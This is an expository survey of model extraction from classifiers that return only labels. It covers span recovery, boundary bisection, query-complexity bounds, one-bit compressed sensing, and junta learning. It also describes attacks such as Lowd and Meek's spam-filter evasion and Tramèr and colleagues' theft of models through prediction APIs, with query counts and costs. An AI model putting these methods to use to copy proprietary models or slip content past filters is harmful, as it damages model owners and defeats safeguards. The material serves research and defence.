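# Adaptive and non-adaptive queries for extracting structure from classifiers that return only a sign or a 0/1 label

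## What a thresholded network reveals and how queries can be chosen

Model extraction means reconstructing a machine-learning model, or some of its properties, from its answers to inputs that an outsider chooses. The model usually belongs to a commercial provider, which runs it on its own computers and returns answers to inputs that customers send. Many such models are classifiers, which assign each input to one of a few classes. A neural-network classifier computes real numbers and then turns them into a decision, and the provider can return only the decision.

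Researchers long regarded returning only a label as a defence against extraction. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) traces this view through four earlier papers on extraction, then describes an attack that recovers a network's weights from labels alone. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) recounts that Baum had already proposed learning a network from the labels of chosen inputs in 1991, with a guarantee for networks of up to four neurons. How many inputs such a method needs depends on the network, what one wants to recover, and whether one must choose all the inputs beforehand or can use earlier answers to choose later ones.

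### The network and its gradient

Jayaram, Woodruff and Zhang (2020), in *Span Recovery for Deep Neural Networks with Applications to Input Obfuscation*, write a thresholded network as

M(x) = τ(σ(Ax)).

The input x is a list of n numbers, such as the 784 pixel values of a small image. A is the first weight matrix, with k rows and n columns, where k is smaller than n and no row is a linear combination of the others. Each row holds one first-layer neuron's weights on the inputs. The function σ is the rest of the network, including any constants added in the first layer, and it outputs a real number, the score. τ compares the score with a threshold and outputs 1 or 0.

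Jayaram and colleagues set the threshold at 1, and Chen and colleagues set it at 0. Subtracting 1 from the score converts the first convention into the second. An output of +1 or −1 carries the same information as a 0/1 label. With several classes, the network computes one score per class and returns the class with the highest score. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, break ties by choosing the lowest-numbered class.

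A query is an input that the user submits to the network. With label-only access, which cryptographers call the hard-label setting, the network returns only its final decision. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) rank this as the lowest of five levels of access. The higher levels return, in ascending order, the label with its confidence, the top few classes with their confidences, the confidences of all classes, and the raw scores. With two classes, a label gives at most one bit of information.

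Suppose for the moment that the user does see the score. Its gradient, the vector of its rates of change in each input coordinate, always lies in a small part of the input space. Move the input from x to x + hv, where h is small and v is any direction. The sums in the first layer move from Ax to Ax + hAv, so the score changes by about h times the inner product of ∇σ(Ax) with Av. That inner product equals the inner product of Aᵀ∇σ(Ax) with v, and hence

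gradient of the score at x = Aᵀ∇σ(Ax) = c₁a₁ + … + cₖaₖ.

Here a₁, …, aₖ are the rows of A, and cᵢ is the rate at which the score changes with the i-th sum. Only the coefficients cᵢ vary with x, so every gradient lies in the span of A, the k-dimensional subspace that the rows generate.

If n = 3, k = 2 and A has rows (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), the gradient has the form (c₁, c₁ + c₂, c₂) for any σ. The direction (1, −1, 1) is perpendicular to both rows, so adding any multiple of it to an input leaves Ax unchanged, and therefore the score and the label too. Two gradients that are not multiples of each other determine the plane spanned by the rows. In general, k linearly independent gradients determine the span, and much of the work in proving that a method recovers it is showing that the network has that many.

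The threshold removes gradient information almost everywhere. If the score is continuous and exceeds the threshold at some input, it also exceeds it at all sufficiently close inputs, so M equals 1 on all of them and its gradient there is zero. Comparing two nearby answers to estimate a slope therefore gives 1 − 1 = 0. The exception is the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the label changes, which for ordinary networks is a surface with no volume. Jayaram and colleagues observe that the gradients at this boundary are the only ones a user could learn.

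Small movements along the boundary keep the score at the threshold, so the score's rate of change in those directions is zero. The gradient, where it is nonzero, must therefore be perpendicular to the boundary. Finding this perpendicular direction, called the boundary normal, gives a vector in the span of A without observing any scores.

Carlini and colleagues show how much information is lost when a user sees only labels from a network that uses the ReLU activation max(x, 0). Along a straight line through the input space, the network's score consists of straight segments, with a kink wherever a neuron switches on or off. A user who sees the scores can locate each kink and work out the weights of the neuron responsible. If the network returns only labels, the user gets "dog" on both sides of a kink and notices only the point where "dog" changes to "car", where in general no neuron switches.

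### What labels leave undetermined

Let g(x) be the score minus the threshold. The label depends only on the sign of g, so multiplying g by 5 changes no label. Multiplying the raw score can change labels. If the threshold is 1, for example, doubling the score moves the boundary to the inputs whose score used to be 1/2. For several classes, Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, describe two corresponding changes that preserve every label. One can multiply all the scores by the same positive number or add the same affine function of the input to each score.

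Multiplying g by any function that is positive everywhere, even a non-constant one, leaves the boundary unchanged, and this can hide part of the span. Suppose that k = 2 and g(x) = z₁·exp(z₂), where z₁ and z₂ are the two entries of Ax. The score depends on both entries, but its sign is the sign of z₁. The boundary is therefore the flat surface z₁ = 0, whose normals are all multiples of a₁, so label queries cannot reveal a₂, however many are made. Theorems about recovering the full span from labels need assumptions that exclude such networks. Carlini and colleagues similarly note that their method cannot find the weights of a neuron that does not affect the boundary.

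Some ambiguities would remain even if the service returned exact scores. For any invertible k-by-k matrix B, replacing A by BA and σ(z) by σ(B⁻¹z) leaves the network's function unchanged. If σ may be anything, one can therefore learn at most the span of A, not A itself. Knowing that σ is a ReLU network of a given shape removes most of this freedom. Jagielski and colleagues describe the remaining freedom, which is to renumber the neurons within a layer, to multiply the weights and bias going into a neuron by some c > 0 and the weights coming out of it by 1/c, or to add a neuron that never contributes to the output. A negative c does not work because it would make the neuron active where it used to be inactive.

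That list may be incomplete. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020), Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov found networks whose outputs agreed to within 2⁻⁴⁵ on all but a billionth of inputs, even though the procedure for matching their weights failed. They suspected that networks have further equivalences.

### Four things one may want

Someone with query access may want the span of A, the decision boundary, the weights up to the equivalences just described, or only a copy that usually gives the same label. The exact weights determine the boundary, and the boundary is enough to build a copy that agrees on every input. Such a copy also reveals the boundary, since its label changes exactly where the original's does, but a copy that agrees only on most inputs may not. The boundary does not determine the weights if σ may be any function. For ReLU networks of known architecture,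 however, Carlini and colleagues recover the weights from the shape of the boundary, up to the same equivalences, apart from exceptional cases such as the neuron that does not affect the boundary.

The span matters for security because of the directions it leaves out, although it does not determine the label of any input. A network with 80 first-layer neurons and 784 pixels, the sizes Jayaram and colleagues used in their experiments, has 704 dimensions in which an attacker can add noise of any strength without affecting the output. They used this to hide images of handwritten digits in noise while the network still classified them as digits with high confidence. The attack is the reverse of the usual adversarial example, in which a change too small for people to notice alters the decision.

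Anyone who knows the decision boundary, and which class lies on each side, can predict every label. An attacker can then compute, without further queries, the smallest change that moves a given input into another class, for example to get a message past a filter.

Weights are worth stealing because training is expensive and because they give access to the model's internal representations. Jagielski and colleagues point out that these representations may encode attributes of an input unrelated to the model's task, which an attacker with a functionally equivalent copy could read. Chen and colleagues count an extraction as successful if, for some fixed c > 0, the copy's score is c times the original's at every input. Matching labels alone do not guarantee this, so the extraction must also rely on knowledge of the network's shape.

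Most weight-recovery methods assume that the attacker knows the architecture. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, drop this assumption for convolutional layers, where each neuron receives only a small patch of the image. The recovered weight vectors are zero outside the patch, so the attacker can work out the size and spacing of the patches from the pattern of zeros. They report recovering the architecture of every model they tested, from labels as well as scores.

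The loosest aim is a copy that usually agrees with the original. Jagielski and colleagues use the term fidelity for how often the two return the same label on inputs drawn from a fixed distribution. They distinguish it from accuracy, which measures agreement with the true labels. Accuracy is enough for a thief who wants a working product, but fidelity, which includes reproducing the original's mistakes, matters more to someone preparing adversarial examples or trying to find out whether a particular record was in the training data.

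An agreement rate means little unless the input distribution is also given. When Jagielski and colleagues trained copies of a clothing-image classifier on its own answers, using fresh randomness, the copies agreed with it on 93.4% of test images but only 60.2% of uniformly random inputs. A copy can thus match the original on most test images and still have a quite different boundary over most of the input space.

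### Fixed queries, adaptive queries and rounds

Queries are non-adaptive if the user chooses all of them, possibly at random, before seeing any answer. They are adaptive if each may depend on the answers to earlier ones. Some methods fall between these extremes and work in rounds. Huseynzade (2025), in *An Exact Rounds-versus-Queries Trade-off for Pointer Chasing, Machine-Checked in Lean 4*, defines a round as a batch of queries that the algorithm chooses using only the answers from earlier rounds, and whose answers arrive together. A non-adaptive method therefore uses one round, though some theorists do not count the first batch and say it has zero rounds of adaptivity.

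A user can send fixed queries in parallel, and Jayaram and colleagues suggest that a provider may find them harder to detect. But an algorithm with a single round must prepare for every possible combination of answers, as Brânzei, Paparas and Recker explain in *Searching, Sorting, and Cake Cutting in Rounds* (2020).

A one-dimensional search shows how many more queries can be needed when they are all fixed in advance. Suppose an input moves along a line segment from position 0 to position 1, its label changes once along the way, from 0 to 1, and the goal is to locate the change to within 1/1000. Fixed queries must test all 999 positions from 0.001 to 0.999 in steps of 0.001, because skipping any of them would leave a gap wider than 1/1000 where the change might lie. Bisection tests the midpoint, keeps the half whose ends have different labels, and repeats. Each query halves the interval,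 so ten queries reduce it to 1/1024. No method can guarantee this precision with nine queries, since nine answers of 0 or 1 can distinguish only 512 cases.

When a round has more than one query, the user spaces the queries evenly over the current interval and keeps the piece where the label changes. The minimum number of queries needed to reach the required precision is then as follows.

| Rounds | Queries per round | Total queries | Final interval |
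|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 999 | 999 | 1/1000 |
| 2 | 31 | 62 | 1/1024 |
| 3 | 9 | 27 | 1/1000 |
| 5 | 3 | 15 | 1/1024 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 1/1024 |

Most of the saving comes from the second round. The query counts follow the general law that Brânzei and colleagues prove for searching a sorted list, where the number of comparisons grows like d·N^(1/d) for N items and d rounds. The gap between fixed queries and bisection widens as the required precision increases. Locating the change to within a millionth takes 999,999 fixed queries or 20 bisection steps.

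The number of rounds does not always affect the number of queries in this way. Huseynzade analyses a chain of lookup tables in which each entry gives the position to read in the next table. With ten tables of 1,000 entries, ten rounds need 10 reads, nine rounds need 1,009 and a single round needs 9,001, so each additional round saves 999 reads.

Bisection also needs two inputs with different labels to start from, and these can be hard to find. Jagielski and colleagues construct small networks that output zero on all but a tiny fraction of inputs. If each coordinate can take p values, extracting such a network with 3w neurons in its hidden layer requires on the order of p^w queries, even with access to raw scores. For 8-bit pixels and w = 4, that is about 4.3 billion. Until a query lands in the region where the output is nonzero, all the answers are identical, so an adaptive method gains nothing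 from choosing its queries one at a time. If the label changes several times along the segment, bisection finds only one of the changes, while the fixed grid shows them all as long as no two fall within the same thousandth of the segment.

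## A linear classifier: fixed queries compared with bisection

The simplest thresholded network is a linear classifier, which is a single neuron. It multiplies each input coordinate by a weight, adds the products and returns the sign of the sum, sign(w·x). In the notation M(x) = τ(σ(Ax)), the matrix A has a single row w, so its rows span the line through w. Papers on this case usually write d for the number of input coordinates. The inputs on one side of the boundary w·x = 0 form a halfspace, so learning theorists call the task learning a halfspace. A halfspace is homogeneous if its boundary passes through the origin.

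Labels do not reveal the length of w, so we can assume it is 1. The goal is then to find a unit vector within distance ε of w. For small ε, this distance is approximately the angle between the two vectors in radians. If the inputs come from a distribution that favours no direction, such as the standard Gaussian, two classifiers whose weight vectors form an angle θ disagree on a fraction θ/π of inputs. A copy with ε = 10⁻⁶ therefore disagrees with the original on about one such input in three million.

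### Counting answer patterns

The answer to a query x shows which side of the hyperplane perpendicular to x the weight vector w lies on. Each query therefore cuts the unit sphere, the set of possible weight vectors, in two. Several queries cut it into cells, and two weight vectors in the same cell produce the same label on every query.

In two dimensions the sphere is a circle, and m fixed queries cut it into at most 2m arcs. At least one arc is then π/m or longer, so even an estimate at its midpoint can be off by at least π/(2m). Guaranteeing an error of at most ε = 0.01 therefore takes 158 fixed queries. Bisection needs nine, because each query halves the remaining arc.

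In d dimensions, m hyperplanes through the origin cut the sphere into at most

2·[C(m−1, 0) + C(m−1, 1) + … + C(m−1, d−1)] ≤ 2·(e(m−1)/(d−1))^(d−1)

cells, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, e ≈ 2.718 and m is at least d. A similar bound appears in Jacques, Laska and colleagues (2011), in *Robust 1-Bit Compressive Sensing via Binary Stable Embeddings of Sparse Vectors*. They illustrate it with three measurements of a vector that lies in a known plane. Three signs can form eight patterns, but at most six of them can occur.

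The user makes one estimate for each cell. The weight vectors within ε of a given estimate fill at most a fraction ½·ε^(d−1) of the sphere, so covering the whole sphere takes at least 2·(1/ε)^(d−1) different estimates. With fixed queries there must be at least that many cells, which gives

m ≥ 1 + (d−1)/(eε).

With adaptive queries the user still receives only m bits, but the later hyperplanes may differ from one sequence of answers to another. Up to 2^m sequences can occur, each with its own estimate, and the requirement becomes

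m ≥ 1 + (d−1)·log₂(1/ε).

For 784-pixel images and ε = 10⁻⁶, the bounds are about 288 million fixed queries and 15,600 adaptive ones. Without constants, the formulas d/ε and d·log₂(1/ε) give about 800 million and 16,000.

Even if w is uniformly random, m fixed queries can locate it to within ε with probability at most (eε(m−1)/(d−1))^(d−1). With half of the 288 million queries, this bound is about 2⁻⁷⁸³. The adaptive bound on the chance of success only halves with each missing query.

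Most fixed queries are wasted because their hyperplanes cut the sphere far from w. The hyperplane of a random query separates two weight vectors at angle θ with probability θ/π. A user left with two candidates 10⁻⁶ radians apart would need about three million random queries, on average, to distinguish them, but only one query if its hyperplane were chosen to pass between them. Jacques and colleagues prove that random Gaussian queries nevertheless come within a logarithmic factor of the best that fixed queries can achieve, so the number of fixed queries needed is close to order d/ε.

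### Bisection one plane at a time

*Near-Optimal Active Learning of Halfspaces via Query Synthesis in the Noisy Setting* (Chen, Hassani and Karbasi, 2016) describes dimension coupling, an adaptive method that comes close to the lower bound. The method turns one search in d dimensions into d − 1 searches on circles. This works because the label of a query in a plane depends only on the projection of w onto that plane.

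Suppose that w is proportional to (3, 4, 12). Queries whose third coordinate is zero depend only on the part (3, 4), which has length 5 and points in the direction (0.6, 0.8), at an angle of 53.1° to the first axis. The user finds this direction by bisection:

1. The query (1, 0, 0) returns +1, so the angle lies between −90° and 90°.
2. The query (0, 1, 0) returns +1, which leaves 0° to 90°.
3. The user takes the midpoint, 45°, and queries the direction perpendicular to it, at 135°. The answer +1 leaves 45° to 90°.
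4. The next midpoint is 67.5°, and the query at 157.5° returns −1, which leaves 45° to 67.5°.

After ⌈log₂(π/ε)⌉ queries, the midpoint of the remaining arc is within ε of the right direction. The user then treats this direction as a single axis and pairs it with the third axis. In the new plane, w is proportional to (5, 12), and a second search finds that ratio. With d inputs, each search reduces the number of axes by one, so a single direction is left after d − 1 searches.

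Errors in the early searches carry over to the later ones. Chen, Hassani and Karbasi prove that if each search is accurate to within ε′ ≤ 5/18, the final error is at most 5ε′(d−1). To guarantee a final error of 10⁻⁶ with 784 inputs, each search must be accurate to about 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰. That takes 34 queries per search instead of 22, for a total of 783 × 34 = 26,622. The table compares this guarantee with the two lower bounds for d = 784.

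| Required error ε | Fixed queries, at least | Adaptive queries, at least | Dimension coupling, sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2,900 | 2,600 | 13,311 |
| 0.01 | 28,800 | 5,200 | 16,443 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 2.9 million | 10,400 | 21,141 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 288 million | 15,600 | 26,622 |

At ε = 0.1, the copy agrees with the original on about 97% of Gaussian inputs. The two lower bounds are almost equal at this precision, so they alone give no reason to prefer adaptive queries. Each further tenfold reduction in ε multiplies the bound for fixed queries by ten but adds only about 2,600 queries to the bound for adaptive ones.

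Chen, Hassani and Karbasi let the user pair the axes in any order, and the order affects the number of rounds. If the user adds one axis at a time, the 26,622 queries must be made one after another. If the user instead pairs all 784 axes, then pairs the 392 results, and so on, the searches at each level are independent and can run in parallel. The total number of queries is the same, but the ten levels take 34 rounds each, or 340 in all. Another version of the method handles labels that are wrong with a fixed probability below one half. *Learning Halfspaces With Membership Queries* (2020) gives another algorithm for homogeneous halfspaces that uses a near-optimal number of labels when the inputs are uniformly distributed.

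### One-bit compressed sensing

The same problem arises in the design of measuring devices that use one-bit compressed sensing. Compressed sensing recovers a signal, which is a long list of n numbers, from a small number of weighted sums of its entries. It works when the signal is sparse, meaning that only s of the n entries are nonzero. In the one-bit version, the device records only the sign of each sum, which makes the hardware simpler and faster. The signal corresponds to w and the weights in each sum correspond to a query, so the counting argument applies here too.

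The error is usually stated in terms of the oversampling factor λ = m/(s·log(n/s)), which is the number of measurements m relative to the number needed to recover a signal with s nonzero entries out of n when the device records exact sums. With fixed directions and signs alone, no method can reduce the worst-case error below the order of 1/λ, up to a logarithmic factor. Baraniuk, Foucart and colleagues (2014) note in *Exponential decay of reconstruction error from binary measurements of sparse signals* that this limit holds even if one knows in advance which entries are nonzero. They show that adaptive thresholds reduce the error to exp(−cλ) for some constant c > 0. The device then records the sign of a·x − τ instead of the sign of a·x, where a is the measurement direction, x is the signal, and each threshold τ depends on earlier answers.

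The device works in batches of a fixed size, on the order of s·log(n/s) measurements. If the current estimate is within distance R of the signal, the device shifts the next batch of hyperplanes to pass at distances on the scale of R from the estimate. The new signs yield a correction that leaves an error of at most R/4. Keeping only the s largest entries of the corrected estimate can at most double this error, to R/2. Each batch therefore halves the error bound, and 20 batches reduce it by a factor of about a million. In one version of the method, the thresholds within a batch do not depend on one another, so 20 batches take 20 rounds.

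The theorem makes several assumptions:

- The signal has at most s nonzero entries, and the device knows an upper bound on its length.
- The measurement directions are random Gaussian vectors, fixed beforehand. Only the thresholds adapt, and the guarantee holds with high probability over the choice of directions.
- Any error in the sums before the device takes their signs is small compared with the final precision. Once the estimate is about as accurate as the sums themselves, it stops improving.
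- The version based on convex optimisation tolerates no flipped signs. A second version, which repeatedly keeps the largest entries, tolerates a limited number.

Baraniuk and colleagues also note that the error can't decay faster than exponentially. Counting distinguishable outcomes, as for adaptive queries above, gives a minimum of about s·log₂(1/γ) bits for an estimate with error γ.

Sparsity reduces the number of signs both approaches need, but fixed measurements still need far more. With n = 784 and s = 20, and again ignoring constants, fixed measurements need about 73 million signs for an error of 10⁻⁶, and adaptive thresholds about 1,000. The result would apply to a linear classifier if the user knew one of its weights, for example that some input had weight −1. That input would then act as the threshold τ, and the user would have to adapt only that coordinate.

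### Choosing from a pool instead of composing inputs

Dimension coupling submits artificial vectors that the classifier may never have received in use. Learning theorists call these membership queries or synthesised queries. In pool-based active learning, the learner draws inputs from the distribution of interest and can request labels only for those inputs. Both methods are adaptive, but the number of queries they need can differ as much as it does between bisection and fixed queries.

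*On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (Wang and Dughmi, 2026) compares choosing queries from a pool with synthesising them, for linear classifiers of the form sign(w·x + b), whose boundary need not pass through the origin. The copy may disagree with the original on at most a fraction ε of inputs, whatever their distribution. In two or more dimensions, a learner choosing from a pool needs on the order of 1/ε labels, no better than labelling inputs at random. In two dimensions, log(1/ε) labels are enough if the learner can synthesise its queries.

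When a pool consists of n points on a circle inside the unit square, a line can separate any one point from all the others. If the classifier labels one unknown point 1 and the rest 0, each answer of 0 rules out only the point queried, so a pool-based learner may have to query nearly all of them. A learner who can query the whole square starts with its four corners. Any line that cuts a piece off the square also cuts off at least one corner, so these queries find an input in each class, and bisection between the two then locates the boundary.

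Wang and Dughmi recount a 2015 proof by Hanneke and Yang that establishes exactly when a pool-based learner can use only logarithmically many labels. Hanneke and Yang define the star number of a family of classifiers as the size of the largest set of points on which some classifier in the family can have any single label flipped, with the rest unchanged, by switching to another classifier in the family. For infinite families, the learner needs only on the order of log(1/ε) labels if the star number is finite, and at least on the order of 1/ε if it is infinite. The points on the circle show that the star number is infinite for linear classifiers in the plane. No one has yet found a corresponding criterion for synthesised queries, though Wang and Dughmi conjecture one.

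A pool can still be useful if the learner has extra knowledge about w. *Actively Learning Halfspaces without Synthetic Data* (2025) considers the case in which w must be one of D known directions. The learner could sort the n pool points along each direction and run D separate binary searches, using about D·log n labels. A joint search, in which each label narrows several of the orderings at once, needs on the order of D + log n labels, which is optimal.

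Researchers long considered synthesised queries impractical because a person asked to label an artificial image may find nothing recognisable in it. This problem matters little in model extraction, where a program supplies the labels. However, a service that accepts only certain kinds of input still limits which synthesised queries can be used.

### Finding the first input of the rare class

For a homogeneous classifier, any x off the boundary gives the user an example of each class, because x and −x have opposite labels. This may not hold if the classifier has an offset b. If the classifier assigns one label to only a fraction p of inputs, random sampling takes about 1/p queries to find the first input with that label. For a network that flags one image in a thousand, that means about a thousand queries before bisection can begin.

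Adaptivity does not reduce the number of random queries needed to find a member of the rare class, so the user may as well send them all in one round. If a random input belongs to that class with probability p, a batch of 3/p inputs contains at least one member with probability about 95%.

The cost of the search stands beside the cost of locating the boundary in the results of Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma (2025), in *Active Learning of General Halfspaces*. They assume Gaussian inputs and allow the labels to deviate from every linear classifier. Their algorithm uses synthesised queries and needs, up to logarithmic factors,

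min(1/p, 1/ε) + d·polylog(1/ε)

of them, where polylog stands for a fixed power of the logarithm. Its error is at most a constant times that of the best linear classifier, plus ε. The minimum appears because a user who tolerates an error above p need not find the rare class at all: a copy that always returns the common label is already good enough. The second term is close to the information limit, since describing a halfspace to within ε takes on the order of d·log(1/ε) bits.

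Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that a learner who selects from a pool of m random inputs needs many more labels, about d/(p·log m) up to logarithmic factors. With fewer labels, the error exceeds p/2 with probability at least 2/3 for some classifier. The learner could do substantially better only if the pool's size grew exponentially with a power of d. With d = 784 and p = 1/1000, the pool-based learner needs on the order of d/p = 784,000 labels, while the synthesised search needs about 1,000 queries to find the first rare input, plus the number given by the second term.

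The factor d arises because random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular to each other. With p = 1/1000, a typical rare input extends a little over 3 units perpendicular to the boundary, while its total length is about √784 = 28. One such input therefore hardly helps the learner guess which other pool members are rare, and finding the next takes about another 1/p labels. The average of the rare inputs points clearly in the right direction only after the learner has found about d of them, because their components perpendicular to the boundary add up and the others largely cancel. A user who can synthesise queries needs to search only once, then composes new inputs near the first rare one and bisects from there.

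Without noise, a user who may submit inputs of any size can avoid this single search, because the offset b hardly matters far from the origin. In the same example, a pair x and −x of length 1,000, about 36 times the typical length, has opposite labels with a probability of about 93%. Diakonikolas and colleagues warn that this method is fragile. Inputs of that size almost never occur under the Gaussian distribution, so an exponentially small amount of label noise can make every answer at that distance meaningless. With such noise, finding the first rare input again takes nearly 1/p queries. Many services also bound their inputs, as pixel values are bounded, so the user cannot submit large enough inputs.

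The search is also unnecessary if the user already has examples of the rare class. Diakonikolas and colleagues show that if a source of random rare-class inputs is available, their algorithm needs only a few, and the term min(1/p, 1/ε) disappears. Attackers often have such examples. A spammer, for instance, may have both a blocked message and an ordinary one.

### The first extractions of linear models

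The spammer's problem led to an early label-only attack, which Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, designed for linear filters. Their attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it accepts. For inputs that vary continuously, the attack recovers each weight as follows:

1. Change the blocked input into the accepted one, one coordinate at a time, until the label flips. The coordinate changed last must have a nonzero weight. Because labels do not show the scale, the attacker sets this weight to 1 or −1.
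2. Bisect along that coordinate until the input lies almost exactly on the boundary, on the accepted side.
3. Move one unit away from the boundary along the same coordinate. The score is now about 1 below the threshold.
4. For every other coordinate, find how far it must move before the label flips, first by doubling the step and then by bisection. If the flip occurs after a change of t, the weight is 1/t.

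A coordinate that has to fall by 4, for example, has weight −0.25. The number of queries per coordinate grows with the logarithm of the required precision, as in dimension coupling. However, Lowd and Meek measure the relative error of each weight instead of the error in the direction of w. If even a very large change to a coordinate doesn't change the label, the attacker treats its weight as zero.

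This scheme did not work on real spam filters because their inputs were not continuous. A word is either present or absent, so the attacker cannot move along a coordinate to find where the label flips. Lowd and Meek proved that with such inputs, even deciding whether a given word can ever change the label is NP-complete. A word with a very small weight can change the label only if some combination of other words brings the score almost exactly to the threshold. Finding that combination can amount to solving the subset-sum problem, which has no known efficient algorithm.

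Their attack therefore looks for an accepted message that differs from the spammer's ideal text in few words, rather than for the weights. It guarantees at most twice the minimum number of changes. They trained two filters on 500,000 hand-labelled Hotmail messages and attacked each filter 1,000 times with each of three word lists. The median number of queries ranged from 9,000, with 1,000 random words, to 261,000, with a dictionary of 23,000 words. The longest run took almost 6.5 million. In 16.3% of the runs against one filter and 27.6% against the other, the attack never found a word that changed the label. The query counts exclude these runs.

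By 2016, commercial prediction services usually returned confidence values along with their labels. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) showed that these values make a linear model easy to recover. Logistic regression returns the confidence 1/(1 + exp(−(w·x + b))), from which anyone can compute w·x + b. Querying d + 1 random inputs, all chosen in advance, then gives d + 1 linear equations for the d weights and the offset. Fixed queries are therefore enough when the score is visible, and adaptive queries would not reduce the number needed.

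Tramèr and colleagues then withheld the confidence values and ran Lowd and Meek's continuous attack on logistic regression models trained on several public data sets. The attack took about 2,050 queries on average and 5,650 at most, about 50 times as many as solving the equations required. Amazon charged $0.0001 per prediction at the time, so the average attack would have cost about 20 cents.

They also trained copies on the returned labels in three ways. One used uniformly random inputs, fixed in advance. Another used line searches to collect inputs near the original classifier's boundary. The third, adaptive retraining, repeatedly trained a copy, selected new inputs along the copy's boundary and obtained their labels. Both adaptive strategies clearly beat the random inputs. Adaptive retraining needed 827 queries on average to produce a copy that matched the original on more than 99% of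 test inputs. It outperformed Lowd and Meek's attack with small query budgets, but that attack was the most efficient once the budget allowed a line search along every coordinate.

Adaptive retraining also had an advantage when the service itself converted category names into 0/1 inputs. The attacker then cannot set those inputs to intermediate values, so the line searches fail. Retraining lost little accuracy on the linear models that Tramèr and colleagues tested.

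*Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018) later applied the theory of synthesised queries to extraction. Its attack uses only sign(w·x) and tracks the weight vectors still consistent with the answers. On the tested data set with the most inputs, it recovered the weight vector to within 10⁻⁴ after 900 queries, which would cost nine cents at $0.0001 each.

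## Functions of a few inputs: where adaptive queries save little

When every answer is 0 or 1, there is a limit to how much adaptivity can save. An adaptive method that makes q queries has one possible first query, at most two possible second queries, at most four possible third queries, and so on. A user could send all of these, at most 2^q − 1 queries, in a single round and then look up the answers the adaptive method would have used. For the ten-step bisection of a line segment, that means 1,023 queries, compared with 999 for a fixed grid. Bisection therefore gains almost as much from adaptivity as any method can. By contrast, fixed queries often do nearly as well as adaptive ones on functions that depend on only a few of many 0/1 inputs.

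### One relevant input among 1,024

Suppose a classifier has 1,024 inputs, each 0 or 1, and its label copies one of them. We can find out which one with ten queries by numbering the inputs from 0 to 1,023 and writing each number with ten binary digits. The first query sets every input to the first digit of its number, the second query uses the second digit, and so on up to the tenth. If the label copies input 613, the ten answers are 1001100101, which is 613 in binary.

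These ten queries do not depend on the answers. An adaptive user also needs at least ten, for the same reason as in the search along a line segment.

In bisection of a line segment, a query at position 1/4 is useful only if the label changes in the left half, so it helps to find out first which half contains the change. The second-digit query, by contrast, splits both groups left by the first query, so the user does not need to know which group contains the relevant input. Ten fixed queries can thus produce all 2¹⁰ answer patterns. For a linear classifier with a given number of inputs, we know from the counting argument that the number of patterns grows only like a power of m, the number of fixed queries.

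The result is the same if the label may also be the opposite of an input, or constant. This gives 2,050 candidates, so even an adaptive user needs 12 queries. Twelve fixed queries are enough: the ten above, one with all inputs 0 and one with all inputs 1. If the last two answers are equal, the label is constant. Otherwise, the answer to the all-zeros query shows whether the label is inverted.

### Learning a function of k inputs

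A k-junta is a function whose output depends on at most k of its n inputs. To learn one exactly, the user must find the relevant inputs and the label for each combination of their values. *Exact Learning of Juntas from Membership Queries* (Bshouty and Costa, 2017) collects the known bounds, several of them due to Damaschke, and improves some. The table gives these bounds up to constant factors, where δ is the probability that a randomised method fails and is at most 1/k.

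| Method | Fixed queries | Adaptive queries |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | between 2^k·log n and k·2^k·log n | between 2^k·log n and k·2^k·log n |
| Randomised | between 2^k·log n and k·2^k·log n | between k·log n + 2^k and k·log n + 2^k·log(1/δ) |

The deterministic lower bound is the same in both columns because it comes from a case in which every answer so far is 0, which gives the user nothing to adapt to. The classifier may always return 0, or it may return 1 only when k particular inputs show one particular pattern. To rule out the second possibility, the user must submit queries that together include every pattern on every choice of k inputs. Such a list of queries is called a universal set, and for k ≥ 2 it contains at least on the order of 2^k·log n queries.

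Random queries form a universal set quite quickly. For n = 1,024 and k = 5, a list of 1,195 random queries is universal with probability at least 99%. An adaptive user can then finish the job in a few steps:

1. Find two queries in the list with different labels, and change the first into the second by bisection, switching half of the inputs in which they still differ each time. After at most ten queries, they differ in a single input, which must be relevant.
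2. Find two queries in the list that agree on all the relevant inputs found so far but have different labels, and bisect again.
3. Stop when no such pair exists. The user has then found every relevant input, and the list already contains the label for each combination of their values.

This takes at most 50 queries beyond the 1,195, so 96% of the queries are non-adaptive anyway.

A universal set alone does not identify the function. For k = 1, the all-zeros and all-ones queries form a universal set, but they cannot distinguish a label that copies input 3 from one that copies input 7. Damaschke found the exact condition under which a fixed list of queries identifies the function. When two candidate functions agree on every query, each query with a given setting of their shared inputs pairs a pattern on the first function's other inputs with a pattern on the second's, and the two functions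 must give these patterns the same label. If chains of such pairs connect all the patterns for every setting of the shared inputs, neither function can depend on its other inputs, so the two are identical. Bshouty and Costa's proof shows that 4,880 fixed queries can meet this condition for n = 1,024 and k = 5, about four times as many as the adaptive method used.

Randomness helps an adaptive user more. Suppose the label is 1 only when five of the 1,024 inputs match one particular pattern. There are about 300 trillion such functions, so identifying one takes 48 bits. Any fixed query returns 1 for only one in 32 of them, so its answer carries about 0.2 bits, and distinguishing all the functions takes at least 240 fixed queries. An adaptive user sends random queries until one returns 1, which takes 32 on average. Switching a block of inputs in that query turns the label to 0 exactly when the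 block contains a relevant input, so bisection finds each of the five in ten more queries, for a total of about 82.

The saving is modest for all k and n. A fixed strategy needs roughly k·log n · 2^k queries, while an adaptive one needs roughly k·log n + 2^k. The product of two positive numbers is smaller than the square of their sum, so the fixed count is at most on the order of the adaptive count squared. For a linear classifier with a given number of inputs, by contrast, the fixed count grows exponentially with the adaptive count as the required precision increases.

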